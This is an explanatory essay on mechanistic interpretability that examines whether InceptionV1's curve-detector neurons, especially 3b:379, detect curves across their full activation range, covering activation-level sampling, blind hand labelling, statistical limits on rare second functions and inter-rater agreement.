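# Checking InceptionV1 curve detectors across their whole activation range

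## The curve-detecting neurons and why their strongest examples are not enough

Curve detectors are units inside image-recognition networks that respond to curved lines and edges. The most closely studied are ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network that a Google-led team built in 2014 to sort photographs into categories. In articles from 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI asked whether these neurons detect curves or only appear to. The group began with the images that excite each neuron most, then examined images that excite it moderately, weakly or not at all, because almost all of a neuron's activations fall in that range.

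### InceptionV1 and what a neuron in it computes

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced the network in *Going deeper with convolutions* under the name GoogLeNet, as their entry to that year's ImageNet challenge. The challenge supplied about 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection for training, each with one of 1,000 labels, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the program's five best guesses. The team averaged the guesses of seven versions of the network and won with an error rate of 6.67 percent.

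InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that passes a 224 by 224 pixel image through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a grid of positions with a list of numbers at every position. The relevant layer here, mixed3b (3b for short), has a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 480 numbers at each. Each of the 480 numbers comes from a different channel, and "neuron" in this work means a whole channel. A neuron applies the same weights at every position, so it produces 784 values per image, one for each position where its pattern could appear.

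The calculation at a position (x, y) has two steps. The first is a weighted sum:

z(x, y) = b + Σ w(c, i, j) · h(c, x + i, y + j)

Here h(c, x + i, y + j) is the value of input channel c at a nearby position, w is the weight for that channel and offset, and b is a constant called the bias. The result, z, is the neuron's pre-activation. In the second step, ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets negative numbers to zero, which gives the activation, max(0, z). The neuron fires wherever its activation is above zero. ReLU discards the differences between negative pre-activations. A neuron at −5 was close to firing and one at −500 was strongly inhibited, but both have an activation of zero.

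Layer 3b has several branches of filters that run in parallel. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, notes that the curve detectors are mainly in the branch whose filters cover five by five grid positions, which contains 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. These filters take in 32 channels, so the sum above has 32 × 25 = 800 terms for each neuron at each position.

Each of those 800 inputs depends on a neighbourhood in the layer beneath it, and so on down to the pixels. The patch of the image that can affect a neuron's value at one position is called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a rule for its width, which starts with one pixel and adds, for each filter or pooling step of width k, (k − 1) times the spacing in pixels between neighbouring positions in that step's input. For a curve detector in 3b, the path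 through the five-by-five filters gives 1 + 6 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 32 + 32 = 91 pixels, less than half the width of the image.

### Ten neurons, one orientation each

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened OpenAI's series of articles on InceptionV1, describes the curve detectors in layer 3b as responding to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. A full circle of that size is 120 pixels across, too wide for the neurons' input window. An arc that crosses the window from side to side covers about 100 degrees of the circle. Each neuron responds most to arcs that bulge in one direction, and less as the arc turns away from it. The neurons respond slightly more when small lines run at right angles to the curve, or when the curve's two sides differ in colour. The group did most of its work with photographs on one curve detector, 3b:379, which is channel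 379 in the layer.

InceptionV1 was trained only to predict 1,000 class labels. Szegedy's team attached two auxiliary classifiers to middle layers to strengthen the training signal that reached the early layers, but these predicted the same 1,000 classes. No one labelled curves, and no term in the objective rewarded detecting them. The curve detectors are a by-product of learning to tell classes apart, such as huskies from other dogs. Later layers use them to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

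Curve detectors do not seem to be unique to InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues also found them in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, though they called this evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports them in the second layer of a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. As in InceptionV1, each detector responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the range of angles.

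### A test case in a dispute about meaning

When the OpenAI group began studying these neurons, researchers disagreed about whether the parts of a neural network mean anything. Olah and colleagues call a feature meaningful if it genuinely responds to a property of the input that a person can put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. By their account, many researchers took the existence of such neurons almost for granted, while others were deeply sceptical. Some sceptics held that networks rely mostly on texture, local structure or patterns too faint for people to notice. Others thought that understandable neurons exist but matter less than the rest, or that researchers had misread the neurons they thought they understood. The argument was hard to settle partly because people lacked words to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that happens to fire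 when the object is present.

The answer mattered greatly to the OpenAI group because a patient researcher can hope to explain a network piece by piece only if its neurons and the connections between them are mostly meaningful.

Nearly everyone accepted that the first layers of vision networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted the ear, car and face detectors that others reported from later layers. Curves made a good test because they are only slightly more complex than edges. Unlike ears, they are also easy to draw by computer in any size and orientation, and layer 3b is close enough to the pixels for a researcher to follow every connection back to the image. The group hoped to persuade sceptics about this one case or, failing that, to find out exactly where they disagreed.

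### What the strongest examples show

Researchers usually learn what a neuron responds to by finding the inputs that activate it most strongly, which they can do in two ways.

One way to get a neuron's strongest examples is to generate them. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the method. The researcher starts from an image of random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's value, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing. So the researcher penalises fine-grained patterns, or shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly between steps so that only patterns robust to these changes survive. To check whether more than one kind of image activates the neuron strongly, the researcher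 can generate several images at once and add a diversity term, which favours images that differ from one another.

For the curve detectors, the procedure produced a curve every time, even with the diversity term. This is good evidence of a causal link, since the procedure adds to the image only what raises the neuron's value (or what the precautions against noise favour). It is also evidence against the neurons being polysemantic, which means responding to several unrelated kinds of thing. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 is 4e:55, neuron 55 in a later layer, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran the diversity term on it, they got cats, foxes and cars. If a curve detector responded about as strongly to something other than curves, the diversity term would probably have revealed it in the same way.

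The other way is to search real photographs for strong examples. A researcher runs the network over ImageNet and keeps the crops that activate the neuron most strongly. For the curve detectors, these crops reliably contain a curve in the expected orientation. Unlike optimized images, they are evidence of the kind of input the network actually receives. They also seem to be easier to learn from. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people strong examples for a neuron in InceptionV1 and asked them which of two new photographs would also excite it. Participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time when the examples were optimized images and 92 percent when they were photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

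Those scores are high, but the task was easy by design. Borowski's team drew one of the two new photographs from among the neuron's strongest examples and the other from among its weakest. A person could do very well without knowing how the neuron responds to images in between. The team mentions the criticism that extreme images may miss features that activate the neuron to, say, 70 percent of its maximum.

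### What they leave open

This evidence leaves two possibilities open. A neuron might behave quite differently at ordinary activations than it does near its maximum. Or it might respond weakly to flat, broken or tilted curves, as expected of a curve detector, but respond just as weakly to something unrelated to curves. Suppose a perfect arc produces an activation of 1,000, while a flattened arc and a patch of fur each produce 150. The fur will not appear among the top photographs. Optimization will not produce it either, because it maximizes activation, and a diversity term only adds variety to the images produced by that process.

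In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove a limit on how well a neuron's responses can be predicted from its extremes. They treat a neuron as a function f from images to numbers and suppose that a perfect feature visualization reveals the images where f is largest and smallest, along with its values there. Someone who always guesses the midpoint between those two values will never be wrong by more than half the range on a new image. No strategy can guarantee a smaller error, because for any neural network there is another with the same extreme images and values on which a given strategy is off by at least half the range somewhere. The same holds if f is known to be piecewise linear, or even monotonic.

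This result concerns the error on the single worst image. It shows that a neuron's maximum cannot rule out erratic behavior away from it, but not that such behavior is common in trained neurons. The same researchers also tested InceptionV1, making a feature visualization for each class unit in its last layer. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a class's visualization differed from those for photographs of that class about as much as the activations for photographs of an unrelated class did. This is a serious problem for visualizations of classes such as cats, but it is less clear that it carries over to a neuron in 3b, which has only a few layers beneath it and a much simpler pattern to match. Geirhos and colleagues did not test the curve detectors.

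*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) gives a more direct warning. It examined a model known to have learned a bias and found that examples from the middle of an output neuron's activation range revealed the bias, while the neuron's strongest examples did not.

Existing methods are enough to fix this. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already pointed out in 2017 that a collection of photographs, unlike an optimizer, lets researchers look at examples from across a neuron's whole range of activations. The problem was that researchers usually kept only the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly.

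### Four claims and the evidence for each

"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, so people who argue about it may have different claims in mind. The OpenAI group distinguished four such claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | Checks that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves themselves make the neuron fire, not something that tends to occur alongside curves | Feature visualization; attribution, which measures how much each neuron in the layer below pushed the value up or down |
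| Generality | The neuron responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture | Drawn test images |
| Purity | The neuron has no meaningful second function; its weak responses to edges and angles follow from the way the network detects curves | Hand labels for images from every activation level; attribution for those images; the weights that build the neuron |
| Family | The neurons between them cover every orientation | Rotated photographs; drawn curves |

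Later work has partly revised the family claim. Gorton found more curve detectors, spread over combinations of neurons, at orientations where no single neuron responds. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) goes further and treats the separate neurons as fragments of one continuous representation of orientation.

Strong examples support purity less than they support causality or generality. Researchers can establish those two claims with positive cases, by showing the neuron enough curves of enough kinds and watching it fire. Purity means that the neuron has no second function, and one could be hidden in any part of the activation range that nobody has examined. The group itself acknowledges that edges and angles excite the neurons a little. Researchers can only tell whether this is a second function or a natural consequence of detecting curves by examining what the weak responses have in common.

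Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Four come from the neurons' behaviour: feature visualization, dataset examples, drawn curves, and photographs rotated until one neuron stops firing and the next begins. The other three come from the weights. A method for detecting curves can be read from the connections into the neurons. Curves are useful to the neurons that take input from them. A person can also set weights by hand to do much the same job, as Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later did in *Curve Circuits*.

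After listing all seven, Olah and colleagues grant that they "don't fully exclude the possibility of some rare secondary case" in which the neurons fire for a different kind of stimulus. They conclude that any such stimuli "are rare or cause weaker activations". A stimulus that excites a neuron only weakly could therefore still be common. 3b:379 fires in about a tenth of cases, and when it does, it usually fires weakly.

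## Sampling images from every activation level

To find out what the weak activations of 3b:379 have in common, a researcher needs images from the neuron's whole range of values. The OpenAI group ran InceptionV1 over ImageNet, recorded the neuron's pre-activations, and plotted how often each value occurs on linear and logarithmic scales. They then randomly sampled images from different parts of the range and arranged them in a grid by activation.

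Each recorded value comes from one crop, the neuron's receptive field at that position. With 784 positions per image, the 1.2 million training photographs yield about 940 million values. A researcher can make the plots from a running count of the values in each narrow interval, without storing every value.

### How often 3b:379 fires, and how strongly

The mean pre-activation of 3b:379 is about −200, well short of firing. The neuron fires in about 11 percent of cases, where a case is one position in one image. On an ordinary plot, the strong activations are so rare that the curve seems to touch the axis long before it reaches them. On a logarithmic plot they become visible, and the part above zero falls along a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means an exponential distribution:

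p(z) ≈ (0.11 / s) · e^(−z/s), for z > 0

The constant s is the average activation among the cases where the detector fires. A fraction e^(−t/s) of those cases have activations above t, so each increase of s in t reduces the number of cases above it to about 37 percent of what it was.

If the neuron separated curves cleanly from everything else, the plot might show two humps with a gap between them. An exponential tail has no gap, so it gives no natural boundary between real detections and noise. The shape also doesn't show what is in the images. A neuron that responded to curves when strongly active and to fur when weakly active could produce the same line.

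The OpenAI group credits the astrophysicist Brice Ménard with first noticing that many neurons' activations follow an exponential distribution. Chapman and Farvardin (2024), in *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, tested the idea on three other convolutional networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. After the first layer, the bell curve fitted the activations very poorly and the exponential fitted much better. The gamma and Weibull distributions fitted better still, but some improvement was expected because both include the exponential as a special case and have an extra parameter. The tails also grew longer from layer to layer. So although the exponential is a good working description of 3b:379, there is no reason to expect the same shape at every depth of a network.

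### Why record values below zero

Recording pre-activations loses no information, because setting the negative values to zero gives the activations. A plot of activations alone would put 89 percent of the cases in a single spike at zero and hide the difference between images that almost activate the detector and images that strongly inhibit it.

That difference can reveal part of what a neuron computes. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to an image lowers the neuron's value. To find such things, they looked for the image patches that gave neurons their lowest values before ReLU. To check that these patches suppress a neuron, they pasted them into a corner of the 100 images that excited it most. In the final layer of VGG-19, this lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94. Random patches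 of the same size lowered it only to 2.68, so covering part of the image did not account for most of the drop.

A negative value does not always indicate inhibition, however. When the inputs from the layer below have no net effect, the pre-activation equals the bias b, which need not be zero. A crop with a value near b might contain nothing that affects the neuron, or several things whose effects cancel.

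### What plain random sampling misses

Drawing crops at random from the whole dataset is the simplest way to collect examples, but it is very wasteful when the activations have an exponential tail. The table below assumes that the neuron fires on 11 percent of crops and that the tail is exactly exponential from zero upwards. The counts are illustrative, not measurements of 3b:379.

| Value of the neuron | Expected among 100,000 random crops | Expected among 800 random crops |
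|---|---|---|
| Does not fire | 89,000 | 712 |
| 0 to s | 6,953 | 56 |
| s to 2s | 2,558 | 20 |
| 2s to 5s | 1,415 | 11 |
| 5s to 10s | 74 | 0.6 |
| Above 10s | 0.5 | 0.004 |

About 11,000 of the 100,000 crops make the detector fire, and about 74 exceed 5s. Only about one crop in 200,000 exceeds 10s. A person can carefully examine perhaps several hundred images, and a random set of 800 would probably contain none above 5s. Those crops are too important to leave out, because accuracy collapsed when Chapman and Farvardin removed the highest activations from their networks, whereas removing low ones did little harm.

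Sampling by level solves the problem by fixing the number of crops from each part of the range. Under the same assumptions, the whole training set would contain roughly 4,700 positions above 10s, which is plenty to choose from. A program can fill all the levels in one pass. For each level, it keeps the first n crops it finds. After that, with probability n/m, it replaces a randomly chosen one of its n crops with the m-th crop in that level. This gives every crop in the level the same chance of selection.

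Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues faced the same difficulty in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), where they paid people to check short descriptions of neurons. They wanted to measure how well the presence of the described thing tracked the neuron's activation across all images, not just those that activated it most. Labelling a full dataset with three raters would have cost about $600 per description, but a small random sample might not contain the described thing at all. The team instead favoured images it expected to affect the measured correlation most, based on the neuron's activation and an image-recognition model's prediction of the content. This matched the accuracy of random sampling with about one thirtieth of the labels. Choosing by activation alone worked less well but was still far better than choosing at random.

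Both methods deliberately distort the sample, so a researcher has to correct for this before drawing conclusions about the whole dataset. If level k contains a fraction P(k) of all crops, and a fraction r(k) of the crops sampled from it show a curve, the estimated share of crops in the dataset that show a curve is Σ P(k) · r(k). Counting curves in the grid would greatly overestimate this share, because strong activations make up much more of the grid than of the dataset.

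### From the strongest activations to the most negative

The grid for 3b:379 shows a steady change in the images as the value falls.

| Part of the range | What the crops tend to show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves much like the one in the neuron's feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Flawed curves: too flat, somewhat off the preferred orientation, or defective in another way |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arcs, with some curves about 45 degrees off the preferred orientation |
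| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation |

A grid of activations would not show the bottom row. The crops that lower the activation of 3b:379 most show curves that face the wrong way, rather than blank walls or random textures. In the terms of Hesse and colleagues, the neuron encodes the presence of one curve and the absence of others. This fits the weights, since Olah and colleagues found that simpler curve detectors in the layer below excite the neurons in 3b when their orientations are similar and inhibit them when their orientations are opposed.

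The weakly positive row gives the most direct evidence about purity, the claim that the neuron has no second function. If the neuron had a second function only at weak activations, this row should contain a recurring kind of image unrelated to curves. The group saw mostly imperfect versions of the strong examples, as one would expect from a curve detector that tolerates some error.

The grid is good evidence against a common second function but weak evidence against a rare one, which a random sample of crops can easily miss. If a second kind of stimulus makes up a share q of a level, a random sample of n crops misses it with probability (1 − q)^n. Fifty crops would miss a stimulus that makes up 5 percent of the level about 8 percent of the time, and one that makes up 1 percent about 60 percent of the time. It takes about 300 crops from a single level to have a 95 percent chance of including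 even one example of the rarer stimulus, and a viewer could easily dismiss a single odd image as noise.

### Choosing the levels and the crops

The levels can have equal widths, or they can be quantiles, which hold equal numbers of crops. If the tail is exponential, the largest activation in a dataset the size of ImageNet would be somewhere near 18s. With ten equal intervals from zero to that maximum, the lowest would hold about 83 percent of all firing crops, and the top five together about one in 8,000. If each interval supplies the same number of images, most firing crops are represented by only a tenth of the grid. Deciles would show few high activations, because nine of the ten would lie below 2.3s and nearly all the images in the last would come from its lower end.

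Gorton used ten intervals of equal width for the curve detectors and other features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the AI company Anthropic's research on a language model, argues for deciles instead of evenly spaced intervals. Its example is a feature Anthropic had named after the Golden Gate Bridge. The median text in which the feature was active had nothing to do with the bridge, according to Anthropic's own automatic rating. Sampling by decile would have included such texts.

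In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) derive activation levels from the data. They sort a neuron's non-zero activations into clusters, use the smallest and largest value in each cluster as the edges of a level, and search for a description of each level separately. Earlier methods of this kind used only the top 0.5 percent of activations. When they moved that threshold, they got different kinds of description, so the choice of boundaries can change the conclusion.

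For 3b:379, activation levels of equal width are a sensible start because they show how the images change as activation rises. But the lowest positive level then needs to be divided further, since most of the firing happens there and a second function would be easiest to overlook.

Neighbouring positions in an image are only 8 pixels apart, so their 91-pixel crops overlap almost completely. One large arc could therefore fill several places in a level with near-copies. Taking at most one crop per image for each level avoids this, provided the researcher picks it at random from the positions whose values fall in that level. Picking the strongest position in every image would leave the weak and negative levels nearly empty, because most photographs have at least one position, out of 784, where the neuron fires.

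Crops near the border also need some caution. Only about a third of the positions have a field of view wholly inside the image. At the rest, the network fills the missing part with zeros, and the edge of the photograph may affect the activation.

Anyone repeating the work should also check that they have the right model, since Gorton found that a widely used port of InceptionV1 contained small errors that changed its behaviour considerably. A mean pre-activation far from −200, or a firing rate far from 11 percent, would be a warning sign.

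### One number for a whole crop

Even a good sample can mislead, because the neuron gives a single number for each crop, with no indication of which part of the crop produced it. Many of the crops that excite 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so someone who saw only these might conclude that the neuron detects clocks.

A clock face has a round rim, hands, numerals and small marks around the edge, and any of these, alone or together, could cause the strong activation. Looking at more crops from the same activation level helps somewhat. If the crops without clocks still contain an arc, the arc is the better explanation. But this comparison cannot separate features that nearly always occur together, such as a curve and the change of colour across it.

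Feature visualization suggests that curves cause the strongest activations, since the images optimized for 3b:379 show curves and not clocks. It does not show why a particular image crop showing grass or fabric activates the neuron weakly. The crop may contain a faint arc that a viewer overlooks, or it may have no arc and excite the neuron for some other reason. Attribution can help tell these cases apart by tracing the activation back to the neurons in the layer below.

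## Labelling the sampled images by hand

The grid shows how strongly each crop excites 3b:379, and a viewer who expects a curve may well see one. The OpenAI group therefore also compared the neuron with the judgements of someone who could not see its activations. Chris Olah proposed the experiment, and Nick Cammarata, another member of the group, labelled more than 800 images by hand.

The group divided the neuron's activations into bins 100 units wide and randomly sampled the same number of image crops from each.

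### Four labels

Cammarata gave each image one of four labels, with the curve in the neuron's feature visualization as his standard.

| Label | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Curve | The image has a curve with a similar orientation to the one in the feature visualization, and the curve crosses most of the image's width |
| Imperfect curve | The image has a similar curve with at least one significant defect: for example, it is too flat, an angle interrupts the arc, or the orientation is slightly off |
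| Unrelated | The image has no curve |
| Opposing curve | The image has a curve more than 45 degrees away from the orientation in the feature visualization |

The "unrelated" label covers straight edges and angles, which the group expects to excite a curve detector a little, but also fur, gravel and empty sky. Weak responses to fur would count against purity and weak responses to edges would not, but a tally of unrelated images combines the two.

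The criteria also leave some images without a clear label. A small ring contains arcs in every orientation, so it has both the preferred curve and an opposing one. A curve 35 degrees off is too far to count as "slightly off" but too close to count as opposing. Such curves are hard to judge by eye because even a 100-degree arc turned by 45 degrees still shares 55 degrees with the preferred one.

The 45-degree border is also about where the neuron stops firing, since curves at that angle had activations near zero in the grid. If the group chose the border after seeing the grid, that choice accounts for some of the separation between imperfect and opposing curves. A rater could avoid this problem by recording an estimated angle for each curve, so that anyone could later move the border and see whether the result changes.

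### Building and reading the stacked plot

After the labelling, the group matched the labels with the neuron's values. If bin k contains n(k) images, and n(L, k) of them have label L, the share of that label in the bin is

r(L, k) = n(L, k) / n(k)

The four label shares in each bin add up to one, so each bin can be drawn as a single column with one colour per label. Placing the columns in order of activation gives the stacked plot. Because the crops in each bin are a random sample, each share estimates the conditional probability that an image has that label, given that the neuron's activation falls in that bin. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) uses the same method on a neuron in CLIP, an image-and-text model.

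The plot does not show how likely the neuron is to fire when an image contains a curve. That probability also depends on how common each bin's values are, which the plot does not show because every column has the same height.

The labels separated cleanly by activation. Strong activations went with curves, intermediate ones with imperfect curves, those around zero with unrelated images, and strongly negative ones with opposing curves. The grid had suggested the same order, but here the person labelling the images did not know their activation values.

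Because the labelling was blind, rater bias can't easily explain the result at the strong end. A rater who was too ready to see good curves would also see them in the weak and negative bins, which would blur the separation between bins. The result at the weak end is less secure. A rater who believes that weak activations come from flawed curves has an idea of what a flawed curve might look like, and could label a fold in a piece of cloth "imperfect curve" without knowing the neuron's activation.

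Sampling error matters too, though mainly for small differences. In a bin of 50 images where half have a certain label, the 95 percent margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Sampling error of that size is far too small to produce the overall pattern, but it could easily produce a bump or dip in one column.

### Curves the rater missed

The separation was incomplete, because Cammarata labelled many of the images that made the neuron fire as neither curves nor imperfect curves. If his labels were right, the neuron often responds to something else.

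The group's main reply is that the labels were often wrong. When it examined these images with attribution, it found subtle curves in many of them. It thinks some of the remaining cases are noisy images that make the neuron misfire. It also suggests that 3b:379 is better than a human at detecting subtle curves.

After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata also began to experience afterimages, and he could no longer tell whether a faint curve was in the picture or an illusion. Afterimages are illusory images that persist after a person has looked at something, commonly a light. Kronemer, Holness and colleagues (2023) found in *Visual imagery vividness correlates with afterimage brightness and sharpness* that people with more vivid visual imagery tend to see stronger afterimages, so the problem may be worse for some raters than for others.

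Afterimages could lead a tired rater to see an arc that is not there and choose "imperfect curve", or to dismiss a real arc and choose "unrelated". Showing some images both early and late would reveal whether the labels drift. Short sessions would also help. The images should be in random order, because a rater who labelled one bin at a time would make most of the late errors in the last few bins.

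The reply about subtle curves is plausible, but it rests on a one-sided check. Looking again at images where the neuron fired and the rater saw no curve can only turn disagreements into agreements. Subtle curves might be just as common in the unrelated images that left the neuron silent, and then finding them in the others would not explain why the neuron fired. A fairer test would have someone search unrelated images from bins above and below zero equally hard for faint curves, without seeing the activations. If 3b:379 detects curves that people miss, the images from above zero should contain clearly more of them. Calling the neuron better than a human would also require evidence that it usually stays silent when there is no curve.

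### How well would a second rater agree?

The only rater was Cammarata, one of the people who held the hypothesis. Without a second set of labels, nobody can tell how much his labels reflect his own judgement rather than the properties of the images. Later studies give some idea of how much raters differ.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues revised their crowdsourcing study as *Beyond Top Activations* (2026). The new version puts the error rate of paid crowd workers at about 23 percent, up from 13 percent in the first, and the saving from selective sampling at about 13-fold instead of 30-fold. It also measures agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

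κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a test with ten neurons whose descriptions were names of fairly unambiguous ImageNet classes. The crowd workers reached a kappa of 0.395, while three of the researchers reached 0.774 on a sample of the same material. In the main study, where automatic methods produced the descriptions and some were vague, the crowd workers' kappa fell to 0.274 for one network and 0.191 for the other.

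Cammarata was surely closer to the researchers than to the crowd workers in care and knowledge, but their task was to decide whether a picture contained a certain kind of object, which is usually easier than deciding whether an arc is "too flat". Agreement can fall considerably as labels get more complicated. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people independently assessed descriptions of 40 features from sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For 92.5 percent of the features, they agreed on whether the description passed, but they chose the same relation label for only 70 percent.

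For 3b:379, raters will probably agree often on clear curves and least often on whether an image is an "imperfect curve" or "unrelated", the distinction that provides the evidence about purity. A single kappa for all 800 images could hide this difference. Reporting agreement for each bin, or a table of which labels the raters confuse, would be more useful.

Labelling errors are especially damaging when a stimulus is rare. Suppose that 3 of 300 weakly activating crops show fur, and a rater with a 23 percent error rate labels each crop as fur or not fur. The rater will mark about two of the three real cases as fur, along with about 68 of the 297 other crops. Even a 5 percent error rate would produce about 15 false cases. A few reports of a second stimulus therefore do not establish that it exists, and someone has to recheck each one.

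### How much 50 images can rule out

Now suppose that the rater makes no errors and that none of the 50 crops in a bin shows fur. Fur might still be present in the bin at a rate too low to appear in the sample. The largest share q that a sample of n crops would still miss at least 5 percent of the time is the solution of

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 50 crops it gives 3/50, or 6 percent (5.8 percent without the approximation). Finding no fur in a bin's 50 sampled crops is therefore compatible with a true rate of about one crop in 17.

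The ImageNet training set has roughly 100 million positions where 3b:379 fires. If half of them fell in the weakest positive bin, 6 percent of that bin would be about 3 million positions, enough to count as a substantial second function.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, advises readers to ask how many patients took part and how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect. Thoroughness matters here too, because a rater may miss some of the examples in the sample. If the rater recognizes a fraction d of them, the limit rises to about 3/(n · d).

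| Crops in the bin, none labelled as the second stimulus | Upper limit on its share, if the rater recognizes every example | Upper limit, if the rater recognizes three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

At 95 percent confidence, getting the limit below 1 percent takes 299 crops with a perfect rater and about 400 with one who recognizes three quarters of the examples. The method also works at other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out for small medical trials. At 99 percent, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and a perfect rater needs 459 crops.

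Pooling the bins does not tighten the limit on how often fur could appear in any one bin, because only the images from that bin count towards it. If none of 800 images showed fur, the rule of three would suggest an upper limit of 3/800, or about 0.4 percent, but most of those images come from activation levels where nobody expects fur. Labelling 300 images in each of 16 bins would take 4,800 images, six times as many as Cammarata labelled. It makes more sense to concentrate the extra images in the lowest positive bins, where the neuron fires most often.

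The rule also applies only to a stimulus that someone has defined and looked for. Some images in Cammarata's firing bins had no visible curve, so the count of unrelated images was not zero. These images would include a second stimulus only if they had something in common, and the label "unrelated" does not show whether they did.

### A better protocol

The first improvement would be to split "unrelated" into straight edge, angle, texture and other, with a short description of anything labelled "other". If the same description recurred in the weak positive bins but not in neighbouring bins, the feature it described would be a candidate for a second function. An "unsure" label would also help by separating images that were hard to judge from those labelled confidently. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* suggests allowing indeterminate ratings for a similar reason.

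At least two more people should label the same images, ideally people who don't know the hypothesis. They need a picture of the preferred curve to judge orientation, but they don't need to know that it came from a neuron. Hiding the activations and covering the whole range would preserve the original experiment's main strengths. These practices are still not standard. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) says that perhaps the most common test is to show people only highly activating inputs and ask whether a description fits them.

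A majority vote is a simple way to combine several raters' answers, but it is unreliable when the thing being labelled is rare. *Beyond Top Activations* instead uses Bayes' rule, starting from the share of images expected to show the thing and updating on each answer. Suppose that share is 5 percent and each of three raters is wrong 23 percent of the time. If two say yes and one says no, the probability that the thing is there is only about 15 percent, although a majority vote would count it as present. Three yes answers raise the probability to 66 percent. With an error rate of 5 percent, the same answers would give 50 and 99.7 percent, so it is better to have a few careful raters than a larger number of careless ones.

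AI models can supply labels far more cheaply, but the evidence on how well they match people is mixed:

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *C2R* (2026) | Three people and GPT-5-mini predicted a feature's activations from its description | 97.3 percent of predictions matched; the scores based on them had a correlation of 0.74 |
| *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) | Three psychologists and a Qwen3 model judged 723 candidate features | The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common |
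| *From Input to Output* | Two AI models judged the same 250 features | Their pass decisions matched 87.1 percent of the time on one score and 80.4 percent on another |

The second result is the most worrying for curve labelling. The model found about three quarters of the features that the psychologists accepted, but they rejected nearly two thirds of the features it selected. From these counts, the two agreed on about 70 percent of the candidates, but kappa is only 0.31 because so many features were easy for both to reject. If a model applied the label "imperfect curve" just as loosely, the neuron would look purer than it is.

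All three studies concern features in language models, so they provide little evidence of how well a model can judge the orientation of an arc in a small crop. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Top Activations*, which used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. SigLIP alone produced about 15 percent more error than the human study. It worked best when the budget allowed fewer than about 100 human ratings per neuron. Combining SigLIP with human ratings worked best between 100 and 1,000, and human ratings alone worked best above that. These thresholds apply to crowd workers and to objects that SigLIP mostly recognizes well, so they may not carry over to curves.

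A model could usefully label thousands of weakly activating crops and pick out recurring kinds of image for people to check. Before relying on it, researchers would need to compare its labels with human ones in each bin, including bins where it labels nothing as unusual. At ten seconds an image, three raters could each label 300 crops from the lowest positive bin in only 50 minutes.

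## Deciding how much weak activations count

In the stacked plot of Cammarata's labels, every activation level has a column of the same height. The levels are far from equally common in the dataset, because 3b:379 does not fire in 89 percent of cases and usually fires weakly when it does. The OpenAI group therefore drew a second plot, in which the height at each level shows how often that level occurs across ImageNet and the colours still show the mix of labels.

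The second plot made the curve hypothesis look doubtful. Strong activations, where most images were labelled as curves, were too rare to see on the plot. Only a small fraction of the images with weak or negative activations were labelled as curves, but there were so many of these images that they seemed to include most of the curves labelled overall.

### How a few wrong labels can hide a good detector

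For a given activation threshold, precision is the share of crops above the threshold that show a curve, and recall is the share of all curves in the dataset that activate the neuron above that threshold. The second plot suggests that 3b:379 has high precision at strong activations but poor recall.

With P(k) again as level k's share of all crops, and r(k) as the share of its labelled crops that show a curve, the estimated recall at threshold t is

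recall(t) = Σ P(k) · r(k) over levels above t / Σ P(k) · r(k) over all levels

The sum in the denominator includes the levels where the neuron does not fire, and P(k) is very large there. A tiny error in r(k) at those levels can outweigh every real detection.

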